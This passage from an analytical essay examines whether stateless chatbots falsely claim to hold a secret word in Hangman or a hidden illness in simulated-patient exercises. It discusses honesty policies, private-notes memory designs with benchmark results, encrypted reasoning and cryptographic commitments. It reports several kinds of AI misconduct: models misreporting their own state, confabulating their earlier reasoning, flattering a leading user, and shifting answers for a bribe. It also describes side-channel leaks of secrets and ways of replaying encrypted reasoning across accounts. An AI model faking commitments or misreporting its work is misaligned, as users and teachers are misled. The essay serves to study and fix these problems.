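"Bullshit" describes the announcement better than "lie" does, at least as an account of how the model produces it, since the model can do so whether or not there is a word. "Confabulation" suits the end of the game, when the model may name a word and present it as the one it had from the start. Charles Fried's theory of lying is also helpful. It holds that every assertion includes an implicit promise that it is true, and that a liar breaks this promise in making it. "I have thought of a word" is nearly an explicit promise, because the host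 is telling the guesser how it will answer from then on. A stateless model without private notes is in no position to make that promise, whatever it believes.

### Whether a game excuses it

The first premise was that the announcement is an assertion. This conflicts with GPT-5.1's reply to the user's challenge, which was that its claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state".

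This is a serious defence. Actors and novelists make false statements without lying, because they don't intend anyone to believe them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a strict personal code of honesty that still makes an exception for words that both sides have agreed may be false. His example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and are free to break them. A magician's audience pays to be fooled. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick game of Hangman may likewise want to enjoy guessing letters and not care how the program arrives at its answers.

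The rules of Diplomacy allow players to lie about where their armies will go, but lying about how many armies they have on the board is cheating. Falsely announcing that a word has been chosen in Hangman is the second kind of lie, because the rules require a word and the announcement assures the guesser that the game has been set up properly. The user also asked the model to think of a word, so the model is reporting that it carried out an instruction, much as it would be by saying "I've sent the email."

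The host's later answers are easier to defend. A novelist who is asked whether the heroine has a brother can make the answer no just by saying so. Similarly, a host who improvises can treat "There is no A" as a decision about the word rather than a report on it. This misleads the guesser only because the host has announced that the word already exists.

How much this matters depends on what the guesser does because of the announcement. The other guests at Wheeler's party misled the guesser on purpose, but the guesser lost nothing except some effort.

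To put a figure on the loss, suppose a guesser pays £1 to guess a number from 1 to 10 once, picks at random, and wins £10 if the host says yes. Against a host who fixed a number in advance, the guesser gets back £1 on average. Against a model in the number-guessing experiment described earlier, the average return in pounds is the sum of the model's yes rates across the ten numbers. It would have been about £1.09 from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 47 pence from Llama 3.1 70B, and nothing from GPT-4o mini. All three models would have made the same false announcement, but the guesser would have lost money on average only against Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini.

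The simulated patient is a more realistic case. In one run, Qwen3 235B first stated that the attending physician "has privately selected a hidden condition". It then told the trainee that the patient had some swelling but no cough or nausea. A teacher might mark the trainee's diagnosis against the illness that the model names at the end. If the model picked that illness only when asked, a trainee who reasoned correctly from the answers can still get the wrong mark, and neither person would notice. Baldelli and colleagues call such an exercise "silently flawed". They cite an estimate that tutoring makes up about 10% of ChatGPT's use.

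The trainee knows that the patient is imaginary, so "I have some swelling" is make-believe. But they don't know that the model hasn't chosen an illness, and they probably wouldn't have agreed to the exercise if they had.

### What the admissions show

The charge of deceptive compliance is based on the three short Hangman chats from November 2025. Baldelli and colleagues say that an honest agent without a stored word would have admitted that it didn't know when asked about the letter "A". They conclude that the models put the flow of the conversation ahead of factual accuracy.

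The user then paused the game and asked for a completely honest answer about whether the secret word was written anywhere in the conversation. All three models said it wasn't. GPT-5.1 added that it had no hidden place to store a word. Claude wrote that it had "responded as if I had one" and would have been making up the pattern as the guesses came in. Gemini called the game "Schrödinger's Hangman", after the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead.

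These replies don't show that the models had known all along, because a model that simply tends to agree with people would have responded in much the same way. The user's message had suggested the answer and given the reasoning for it: if the model couldn't see the word, "please admit that you don't actually 'have' the word right now". Two of the replies opened by telling the user that they were "absolutely right", and the other opened with "You're right to ask".

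The models also didn't need any earlier knowledge to answer correctly, because the question was about the conversation, which was in their input and didn't contain the word. A correct answer is therefore no evidence of what the models knew when they announced the word.

Gemini's reply gives a more specific reason for doubt. Gemini wrote that it had been looking for any word that fitted the board and "wasn't checking against one specific word". According to the reasoning summary from its previous turn, however, it had been checking against JUNGLE. The model no longer had that reasoning, so it described how a model without a memory would plausibly have played. Its honest answer about the missing word came with an inaccurate account of how it had reached its previous answer, a fair example of confabulation.

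At the end of the same reply, the model offered to continue the game once it had mentally "locked in" a word such as RHYTHM or SYSTEM. A few lines earlier, it had explained that it forgets anything it doesn't write down. It probably would not have made the offer if it had been applying that explanation to its own next move.

A fairer test would ask a neutral question, such as how the model keeps track of its word, and would ask the same question of a model that does have a word in its private notes. If the second model also says it has no word, the first model's admission is worthless as evidence. The experimenter could also ask before the game whether the model can keep a word secret between turns. A model that answers no and then claims to have chosen a word would come much closer to lying, because its earlier answer would be in its input when it made the claim.

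Baldelli and colleagues are more forgiving elsewhere in their paper. They write that a model without private memory must either keep the game going by inventing a hidden state or stay truthful by denying that it has one. That makes the problem sound like one of design, and part of the responsibility then falls on the company that built the chat service. The company knows that its software discards the reasoning text and that users will ask for guessing games.

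### An even number for charity

In an earlier experiment, ChatGPT seemed to lie for money. Behavioural economists sometimes ask people to toss a coin in private and pay them if they report heads. If far more than half report heads, some of them must be lying, though nobody can tell which ones. A blogger tried a similar test on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The blogger first asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In one condition, the blogger then just asked for the number. In the other two, the blogger offered to donate $5 or $50 to charity if the number was even. Each condition had 40 runs, each in a new chat.

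The model always said 7 without an offer and always gave an even number with either offer. GPT-4o, also from 2024, gave much the same results. The blogger then offered the money to ChatGPT itself, and again got odd numbers without an offer and even numbers with one. In many of these replies, ChatGPT thanked the blogger but explained that an AI assistant couldn't accept donations.

In the coin experiment, a person who reports heads after throwing tails misreports something that happened. ChatGPT lied in the same way only if it had thought of 7 and then claimed to have thought of 2. If it had no number, it had nothing to misreport. It chose a number when asked for one, and by then the offer was part of the text it based its choice on. The blogger also raised this doubt and wondered whether "confabulation" might be a better word.

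If the model had no number in mind, "The number I was thinking of was 2" is still false, but so is the answer 7 from a model that nobody tried to bribe. The offered bribe changed which false statement the model made, but it doesn't show that the model became less honest.

The best reply to this is that if a model says 7 in all 40 runs, perhaps 7 really was its number, just as PYTHON can be the word of a host who uses it every time. Another of the blogger's variations counts against this. Before asking for the number, the blogger asked whether it was greater than six, and the model nearly always said yes. When no money was on offer, about a quarter of the final answers were then something other than 7. Since 7 is greater than six, the extra question would not have changed a number that had been fixed at 7 from the beginning.

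With the offers, 77 of the 80 final answers in this variation were even, and the usual choice became 8. The model's earlier answer that its number was greater than six had ruled out 2 and 4, while 8 satisfied both that answer and the offer. This is what one would expect if the model postponed its choice and one of the possible answers came with a reward.

The results show that an incentive can influence a model's postponed choice, which would matter in any game where the host gains from a particular outcome. To test whether a model would lie about its number, the experimenter would have to make sure the model had one, for instance by storing a 7 in its private notes before making the offer. An answer of 8 would then contradict the record. Closer to such a test was the experiment in which models kept their chosen object in a labelled field and denied it under threat of shutdown.

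The blogger promised ChatGPT donations but never paid them. By the traditional definition, the promise wasn't a lie, because a lie must be addressed to someone the speaker takes to be a person.

### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The texts quoted here both contain rules that apply to Hangman, though neither mentions the game.

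Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a higher standard of honesty than most people observe, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to love an unwelcome present. Claude also should not lie about itself or its reasoning, or try to give the user a false impression of itself. These rules cover only sincere assertions, not performative ones, which both Claude and the user know are not a direct expression of Claude's own views. If a user asks Claude to play a role, or even to lie to them, Claude can say false things without breaking the rules.

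In Hangman, the user expects the host to hide a word but doesn't know that there is no word, so the announcement fails the "both speakers know" condition for a performative assertion. The constitution also describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A user who only wants entertainment might well consent to an improvised game, but a trainee doctor whose marks depend on the illness probably wouldn't. Because the definition requires an attempt, a model that announces a word out of habit might not count as deceiving the user.

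The constitution also has rules for operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. They may give Claude another name and personality, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. An operator who runs a medical exercise and instructs Claude to say it has chosen a hidden illness, without storing one anywhere, would seem to break that rule. The chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took place two months before Anthropic published the constitution, so the chat can't count as a breach.

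OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the company's current rules, organized around five values, on 29 October 2026. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that says it has thought of a word is making a claim about what it has done.

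An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more specific. By default, the model should not mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It should also be forthright about its capabilities and actions, especially those a reasonable user might find surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a reasonable guide.

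Users could override that rule, but only explicitly. In one example from the 2025 document, the model may invent government statistics for a satirical article, because a user who asks for invented figures can't reasonably expect true ones. A request to "think of a secret word, but don't tell me what it is" explicitly asks the model to withhold something, but not to pretend. Most users would probably be surprised to learn that the word doesn't exist, and the rule specifically calls for disclosing surprising facts.

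These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using one of those models, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. It graded GPT-4o as following the Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87% and GPT-5 Thinking itself in 89%. The prompts covered the whole Spec, most of which has nothing to do with honesty, so the scores don't show how often a model would fake a commitment.

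### What an honest host could say

A model that can't store a secret word between turns has several honest ways to respond to a request to play Hangman. The three models suggested most of these after the user challenged them.

| Reply | What it costs the game |
|---|---|
| Explain that there is no fixed word, and promise that at least one word will always fit the answers | The guesser has no secret to discover |
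| Write the word in the chat, in a code or behind a spoiler cover that the user has to click | The guesser can look |
| Ask the user to think of a word, and do the guessing | The user doesn't get to guess |
| Suggest another game | There is no Hangman |

The first reply takes less away from the game than it may seem to. The guesser can still win or lose, and Wheeler's party guests showed that a game without a secret word can be fun. One sentence of explanation would be enough. But the promise in the reply is also a kind of commitment, and the model has to be able to keep it. Claude warned that it might contradict itself if it improvised, and the long guessing games described earlier suggest that the warning was reasonable.

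GPT-5.1 proposed hiding the word behind spoiler formatting. The game then has a real word, which the model can read at every turn. This relies on the guesser not looking, so it suits a game among friends but not an exam. Swapping roles avoids the problem, since a person can remember a word without writing it where the other player can see it.

Gemini offered to restart the game and print a hash, a code computed from the word, so that the user could check at the end that the word hadn't changed. But a hash is designed to be hard to reverse, so on the next turn the model would have the code and no easy way to recover the word from it.

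A model could also skip the announcement and just print six blanks. The game would work just as well, and the model would no longer be asserting anything false. But people take six blanks to stand for a six-letter word, so the guesser would still falsely believe that the model had chosen one. Mary's answer to John misleads in the same way, and Anthropic's rule against false impressions covers misleading implications as well as false statements.

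For a casual game, a short explanation followed by improvisation seems the best of these. This isn't enough for the simulated patient, because the teacher would still have no correct diagnosis to mark against. The honest reply is that the exercise can't go ahead until someone writes the illness down where the model can read it but the trainee can't.

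## Giving the model private notes

A developer can put a secret word in any of several places that the model can read and the guesser can't. The software around the model then keeps the word between turns. The model still starts from text at each turn, but that text now includes the secret word.

### Four ways to keep the word

The simplest way to give the model private notes is to keep its reasoning text. If the application had sent Gemini's reasoning back with the next message, the model would have had GALAXY in its input when the user asked about "A", and could have filled in both A's.

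A developer can also give the model a notes file and tools for editing it. Baldelli and colleagues built agents this way, with separate sections in the notes for plans, facts and current observations. They told the model to save anything it may need, because its reasoning will be gone once it replies. But the model decides when to write, so a host that thinks of "planet" and prints six blanks without calling the tool loses the word, just as Gemini did.

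A fixed procedure takes this decision away from the model. In the researchers' version, the model can read the notes but not change them when it answers the guesser. After each reply, the software calls the model again to update the notes, giving it the old notes, the conversation, the latest reply and the reasoning behind that reply. In one game, the notes that GPT-OSS 120B kept this way contained the word "puzzle", the three remaining lives, and the wrong guesses "S", "R" and "A".

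Finally, program code can hold the secret and work out the answers. The program draws a word from a list, checks each guess against it and passes the result to the model, for example that there is an "A" in third place. The model only turns this into conversation. It can't reveal the word, because the word is never in its input, and a random draw from a long list avoids the words models tend to pick, such as "planet". The program makes the commitment rather than the model, but this makes no difference to the guesser.

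The drawback is that someone has to write the rules into the program. Hangman takes only a few lines of code, but a simulated patient needs a table of illnesses and symptoms, and the model has to improvise if the trainee asks about something that isn't in the table. As a compromise, the program can pick the secret at random and write it into the model's notes. The secret is then fixed in advance, and the model can still answer open-ended questions about it.

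### Writing the word on the screen in code

A secret can also stay in the visible conversation if it is written in a code the guesser can't read. *The Stateless AI Guessing Game*, Andrew Mayne's account of working with early models, describes a numeric code that Mayne calls "base 10", presumably meaning the decimal numbers that computers use for letters. In that code, "planet" is 112 108 97 110 101 116. Base64, a common way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, turns the same word into cGxhbmV0.

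Neither code has a key, so anyone who recognizes it can decode it. A regular player may not even need to decode it, because the same word always produces the same string. Base64 also converts three letters at a time, so every word that begins with "pla" begins with "cGxh" in code. Writing the word in Hindi or Japanese hides it only from players who can't read the language.

One advantage of a coded word over private notes is that the guesser has a copy of it. If the host later claims the word was "python", the guesser can decode the string and find "planet".

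### Results with memory

Baldelli and colleagues tested models with several kinds of memory using the branch test, in which a model has to confirm the secret it reveals and reject four other secrets that also fit. Without memory, none of the four models passed the test in more than 12% of its Hangman games or 26% of its patient games. The table shows the results with memory. In both of the table's methods that use notes, the model rewrote all its notes at each update.

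| Task and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman: retained reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman: notes edited by tool | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Hangman: fixed procedure | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Hangman: four retrieval systems | 0–6% | 6–14% | 2–6% | 2–8% |
| Patient: retained reasoning | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Patient: notes edited by tool | 46% | 50% | 14% | 26% |
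| Patient: fixed procedure | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |
| Patient: four retrieval systems | 0–4% | 2–50% | 8–20% | 6–28% |

With retained reasoning or the fixed procedure, every model passed most of its Hangman games. The models could therefore play the host, but had previously lacked a secret word to work from.

Letting the model manage its own notes worked less well. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of Hangman games when it had to decide when to save something and 92% when the procedure did this for it. The smaller models often did worse with more precise editing tools, which add, delete or replace single lines. With the fixed procedure, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 76% to 30% when it had to write its updates as patches, while Qwen3 235B scored 100% with every tool.

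The researchers treat retained reasoning as an upper bound, but the fixed procedure scored higher in five of the eight comparisons. The largest gap was for GPT-OSS 120B as a patient, where the fixed procedure scored 96% and retained reasoning scored 54%. Perhaps a short note naming the illness is easier to use than pages of reasoning that mention several, although the researchers don't examine this. Small gaps are weak evidence with 50 games per score. When the researchers repeated the Hangman test with GPT-OSS 120B, retained reasoning scored between 94% and 100%, compared with 82% the first time.

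Qwen3 32B did badly as a patient with every kind of memory, never passing more than 20% of games. It typically failed by naming the illness during the conversation, which a better memory doesn't prevent. Baldelli and colleagues argue that private notes resolve the conflict between honesty and secrecy, because the model can record its secret truthfully in them. For Qwen3 32B, private notes made almost no difference. It might have done better if a program had held the illness, since the model would have had no secret to reveal.

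### Why retrieval memories fail

The four retrieval systems, Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, are designed to help assistants remember long conversations. They store pieces or summaries of what people have said, search for those relevant to the latest message, and add the results to the model's input.

In Hangman, these memory systems mostly repeat what the model can already see. During one game, Mem0 supplied the facts that the user wanted to guess "H", "B" and "I", had six lives and had asked the assistant to host. LightMem returned the user's guesses and part of the rules. MemoryOS returned recent exchanges, and its section for the assistant's own knowledge was empty. None of the entries included the secret word, because it had never appeared in the conversation that these systems record.

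Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieving information is different from maintaining a private state, but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a search can't find a word that was never stored. The fixed procedure had an advantage because its updates drew on the model's reasoning text, which contained the word. A retrieval system that stored the same text might well find "planet" when the guesser asks about a letter, but the researchers didn't test this.

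GPT-OSS 120B did surprisingly well with Mem0 retrieval, passing half of its patient games, as many as when it edited its own notes. A preference for one illness could explain this without any memory of a choice, as it could for the plain model's 26%. But the preference would have to be stronger, at about 80% for one illness and 5% for each of the four others.

### What retained reasoning costs

Retained reasoning added roughly ten times as much text to the model's input as the other methods, and the amount grew with every turn. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens. But this comparison counts only the private text that the model receives when it answers, not the fixed procedure's second call, in which the model rereads the conversation and its latest reasoning to update the notes. The procedure therefore doesn't necessarily reduce total computation tenfold.

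### Which services now keep reasoning text

Baldelli and colleagues write that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning text between turns, and an earlier version of OpenAI's guide described the same practice. The default for developers has since changed on many newer models. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer turns this off. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists most of its recent models as keeping it too, and Google's *Thought Signatures* dates the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, whether earlier reasoning is kept depends on whether the model has called a tool, such as a search engine.

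| Company | Earlier reasoning kept by default | Earlier reasoning dropped by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | models before GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 |
| Google | Gemini from 3.5 Flash | earlier Gemini models |
| DeepSeek | after a tool call | without a tool call |

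Under DeepSeek's rule, a model hosting Hangman keeps the reasoning that contains its secret word if it looked the word up with a dictionary tool, but loses that reasoning if it just thought of the word. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, describes a mode that keeps reasoning between tool calls but discards it at the user's next turn. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can ignore these defaults and keep all the reasoning, as the Hangman researchers did with GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

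Even where reasoning is kept by default, the model has to receive it again. Developers using OpenAI's interface must either link each request to the stored conversation or send back every earlier item, including the reasoning. Google's official programming libraries send the reasoning back automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. Google's newer Interactions interface stores the conversation on Google's servers by default. The stored conversation includes the reasoning, according to *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Korean version of Google's guide to thinking.

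These rules are for developers, and the practice in consumer apps is less clear. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says only that Claude.ai and Claude Code handle the reasoning for the user. According to the documentation for ReqLLM, an independent programming library, OpenAI's coding tool Codex uses persistent reasoning with GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published the same details for ChatGPT and the Gemini app.

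Even when a service keeps a model's reasoning, the secret word may never have been written there, or it may be lost later. Anthropic's newer models decide how much to reason and can skip it for simple requests, which might include a game of Hangman. Google suggests that developers clear old reasoning to save money in long conversations or for simple queries. Switching models can also remove the word. If a player switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the new model receives the transcript without the reasoning and has to invent a word that fits the board. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's own interface preserves the reasoning.

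### Encrypted reasoning

Companies that keep reasoning text usually don't want customers to read it, but the customer's application often has to carry the conversation from one request to the next. So the company sends the application an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The application returns it with the next message, and the company's server decrypts it and includes it in the model's input. Google Cloud compares this to a "save state". In Hangman, the developer's computer would hold the word "planet" in an encrypted string that the developer couldn't read.

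In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tested how well this works. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected any string Green had altered. But they accepted unaltered strings in other conversations and even from other accounts, which suggested that each company used one key for all its customers.

Acceptance alone doesn't show that the model uses the reasoning, and Green usually saw no effect. In one test, however, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one conversation. Green then copied the encrypted string to a different account, and the number appeared there without prompting. If the model had also been told to keep the information to itself, it mostly did so in the new conversation too. According to an August update to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, other researchers had by then turned the idea into a working attack.

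Both companies now restrict such copying on their newest models. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's interface removes reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it, or if the request carries a different user identifier. On four recent models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, use it. Anthropic also checks the preceding conversation, because users had been able to edit it so that Claude printed its reasoning, which they could then use to train other models.

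These checks don't protect a Hangman word from a guesser who can branch the conversation. Adding a question at the end changes nothing before it, so the reasoning stays in place. The guesser can ask for the word on one branch, then return to the point before the question and guess the word. For the same reason, researchers can still run branch tests on these services.

Green also found that a secret can leak through the time a model spends reasoning. A model's instructions contained a secret number and told the model never to disclose it. Green asked the model to do a short calculation if a particular binary digit of the number was 0 and a long one if it was 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. Both the length of the encrypted reasoning and the time until the reply revealed the digits.

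A Hangman player could similarly ask the model to work silently through a long sum if the word contains a "Q". This could work whenever the model has the word in its input, whether from retained reasoning or from notes, but not if only the program stores the word, because the model then couldn't check it for a "Q".

### How far "stateless" still applies

Each request to a model is still stateless, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, but a service can supply the model's earlier reasoning or notes along with the transcript. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover such a service, because it applies to agents that work from the transcript alone. The failures of plain models in the branch test, and of Gemini in the November 2025 game, therefore don't show that models would also fail on a service that keeps their reasoning. On such a service, a model that says "I have thought of a word"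 can keep that commitment if it wrote the word down; otherwise, the commitment is still faked.

### What private notes can't guarantee

Private notes don't stop a host from switching its word from "planet" to "python" after the player guesses "A". The host can rewrite its notes and then truthfully report that the word in them has no "A".

A high score in the branch test doesn't rule out that the host switched words earlier in the game. All the branches start from the notes after several turns, so a host that switched words on the third turn could still answer consistently on every branch. The score also depends only on whether the model confirms or rejects whole words, not on whether it placed the earlier letters correctly. A developer can prevent switching by having the software refuse changes to the secret once it is set, or detect it by saving a copy of the notes after each turn.

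The guesser can't check either of these safeguards. Even if the host shows its notes at the end, it could have written them just before.

The service's operator, by contrast, can usually read and change the notes. Encrypted reasoning hides the word from the developer but not from the company that runs the model. Even then, a summary of the reasoning may reveal the word to the guesser, as it did with GALAXY.

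None of this matters much to a teacher who sets up the simulated patient and wants a fixed diagnosis to mark against, because the teacher is the operator and can look at the file. It matters a great deal to someone betting against the operator, who would need, before the first guess, evidence that the word can't change.

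## Cryptographic commitments, sealed bids and simultaneous moves

Rock-paper-scissors is fair because both players show their hands at the same moment. In a text conversation, one message always comes before the other. If a user types "rock" and the model replies that it had already picked paper, the user has no reason to believe it, because "rock" was in the model's input when it wrote "paper". If the model goes first, the user can read "paper" and type "scissors". With private notes, a model could record its move in advance and stick to it, but the user can't see the notes and so can't tell whether it did.

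Whoever moves first therefore needs a way to fix a move without showing it. A commitment scheme, the digital substitute for a sealed envelope, does this. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) explains it with a locked box. In the commit step, one player writes a value on paper, locks it in a box, gives the box to the other player and keeps the key. In the open step, the first player hands over the key. The scheme is binding because the first player can't change the value after giving away the box, and it is hiding because the other player can't read the value without the key.

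In the digital version, the box is a string $C$ that the first player computes from the value $v$ and a long random string $r$, the nonce:

$$C = \mathrm{commit}(r, v)$$

To open the commitment, the player reveals $r$ and $v$, and the opponent repeats the computation to see whether it gives $C$. In rock-paper-scissors, the model would send $C$ for "paper", the user would type "rock", and the model would then reveal "paper" and the nonce. Only one of them has to commit, since the user can send a move in plain text once the model can no longer change its own.

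### Flipping a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines that Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then hear Alice say that she is flipping the coin and that he has lost.

In Blum's solution, Alice picks a large whole number and puts it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. She sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether her number is even or odd, which serves as his call in the coin toss. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob puts it through the same function to check that she hasn't swapped it for another.

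This works only if the result reveals nothing about whether the number is even, which is hard to guarantee. Blum therefore devised a version in which Alice squares her number and sends the remainder after dividing by $n$, the product of two 80-digit primes. The numbers that lead to any given remainder fall into two equally large groups, and Bob guesses which group Alice's number belongs to. He can't work this out however long he computes, because both groups lead to the same remainder. Alice could cheat only by finding a number from the other group, and anyone who has a number from each group can easily factor $n$, so she is bound for as long as factoring $n$ is infeasible. Blum assumed that a thousand of the fastest computers of 1980 couldn't factor $n$ in five years, and he barred either party from going to court more than five years after $n$ was published.

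Damgård and Nielsen describe a simpler version that works with any commitment scheme. Alice commits to a random 0 or 1, Bob sends a random 0 or 1, and Alice opens her commitment. The coin is heads if the two digits match and tails if they don't. As long as one of them chose at random, the result is random.

Blum saw that this could force someone to make a random choice even when it would suit them better not to. A Hangman host could use it to avoid favourite words. Suppose both players have the same numbered list of 10,000 words. The host commits to a number, the guesser sends another, and the host adds the two, subtracts 10,000 if the total is too high, and uses the word at that position. The host can't steer the game towards "planet", and the guesser doesn't know the word because they don't know the host's number. (The host should still get its number from a random generator, because a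 guesser who could predict the number would also know the word.)

Alice can still refuse to open her commitment after hearing a correct guess. To deal with this, Blum had both parties sign their messages so that a judge could make them finish. Hangman could use the simpler rule from Halpern and colleagues' envelope game, so that a host forfeits if it won't open its commitment.

### Why a scheme can't be perfect in both respects

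Damgård and Nielsen give a short proof that no commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against players with unlimited computing power.

Suppose Alice commits to 0 and sends $C$. If the hiding is perfect, there must be another nonce that gives the same $C$ for 1. Otherwise Bob, given unlimited time, could try every nonce, find that none of them works for 1, and conclude that Alice chose 0. But Alice, also given unlimited time, could find the nonce that works for 1 and open $C$ as 1, so the binding is not perfect.

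The proof applies whenever two players exchange messages and each sees everything the other sends, as in a chat transcript. If the transcript determines the value, a reader with enough computing power can work it out; otherwise, a sender with enough computing power can choose among the values it allows. A game of Hangman only requires that both be infeasible on real computers.

### Committing to "planet"

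The usual scheme uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters called its hash. The same text always has the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to find a text with a given hash, or two texts with the same hash.

A game with a commitment could go like this:

1. The host's software draws a nonce of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from "a" to "f", and puts it in front of the word "planet".
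2. Before the first guess, the host publishes the hash of the combined text.
3. The guesser tries "D", "A" and "T". The host answers that there is no "D", an "A" in third place and a "T" in sixth.
4. At the end, the host reveals the nonce and the word. The guesser computes the hash on their own computer and compares it with the published one.
5. The guesser checks all three answers against "planet".

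The last step is easy to forget, but it is needed because a matching hash shows only that the word didn't change. A host that committed to "planet" and then said the word had no "A" would pass the fourth step but fail the fifth.

If the host leaves out the nonce, the guesser can find the word without guessing any letters, by hashing every word in a dictionary until one matches the commitment. An ordinary laptop can compute well over a million hashes a second, so hashing 100,000 words takes a fraction of a second. A secret number from 1 to 10 takes at most ten hashes. AI agents can do this too. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) describes a test in which a search agent had to recover a hidden name from its hash. The agent fetched a list of the models that Google had published on Hugging Face, hashed every name, and found the match.

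With the nonce, the guesser would have to try $2^{128}$ different strings in front of each word. At a trillion hashes a second, testing "planet" alone would take about ten billion billion years.

Both players should agree on the length of the nonce beforehand. Suppose the secret is a bid of 50 and the nonce ends in a 9. If nobody has fixed the length, the bidder can later claim that the 9 was part of a bid of 950, and the hash would still match.

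The nonce should also come from a random generator rather than from the model. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a way to make models choose more randomly by having them write a random string and then calculate the choice from it. One 31-character string in the paper never repeats a character and, from the fifth character onwards, rotates strictly through a lower-case letter, a capital, a digit and a symbol. More than 99% of 31-character strings drawn at random from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard would contain a repeat. A guesser who knew about such habits would have far fewer nonces to try. There might still be too many to search, but using a random generator avoids the risk.

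### Getting a model to produce a real hash

A language model can easily write 64 characters that look like a hash, but writing the correct ones is harder. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) assumes that a model may have memorized the hash of a common string such as "hello" but can't compute the hash of a new one without a tool. If so, the only hashes a model gets right from memory are ones that a guesser could look up.

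The claim that models can't compute new hashes is a little too strong. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B work through MD5, an older hash function, one step at a time. MD5 updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. In the basic version of the experiment, software tools did all the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from each call to the next.

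With the model running on one company's servers, 34 of 105 sessions produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. The other 71 sessions looped, stopped early, or were development runs that had been cut short, so the overall success rate is hard to determine. Even 21 correct hashes out of 34 implies high accuracy at each step, about 99.75% if mistakes at different steps are independent. The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the model's reasoning text between calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help, and the model then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps.

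Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with more copies of the model, which did each calculation three times and took a majority vote. They report that the models could compute a whole hash this way without a calculator.

In a real game, one line of code could compute the hash instantly and without mistakes, so there is no need for a model to work through it. MD5 is also unsafe for commitments because cryptographers can construct two texts with the same MD5 hash, so the hash doesn't bind a player to one text. SHA-256 would be harder for a model to work through because it keeps eight numbers instead of four. The model in *String Seed of Thought* did a much simpler calculation, reducing its string to a number from 0 to 99 with sums small enough to do in its reasoning text. But about one word in a hundred would share any given result, so a host that used this as its hash could easily find another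 word to switch to.

Baldelli and colleagues recorded a chat in which Gemini 3 offered to restart Hangman with a hash. The chat ends there, so nobody knows what the model would have printed. The offer did not mention a nonce or a tool for computing the hash.

Without a tool, Gemini would probably have printed an invented string, which would have been another faked commitment. It would also have been more convincing than "I have a word in mind", since a user who sees a hash is likely to assume that it was computed from a word. The guesser could expose the invention at the end by computing the hash independently. Asking the model whether the hash matches would not help, because it could also invent a successful check.

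### What the host still has to store

Even with a real hash, the host needs the word at every turn and the nonce at the end, so the software has to keep both in private notes or in a program. If the software loses the nonce, the host can't prove that the word was "planet", even if the word itself is still stored.

The hash in the transcript can't replace this memory, because the nonce that prevents the guesser from working out the word from the hash also prevents the host from doing so. The developer also has to hide the tool call from the guesser, because the code that computes the hash contains the word.

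A chat interface creates a further problem. Bob can guess only once on the telephone, but a chat user who can return to an earlier point in the conversation can guess heads, see the model open its commitment to tails, then go back and guess tails. The commitment is the same on both branches, so this user never loses. To prevent this, the service has to record the user's first guess outside the conversation and refuse to open the commitment for a different one. Blum's signed messages would serve the same purpose, since Bob's signature would be on both guesses.

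### Checking the answers during the game

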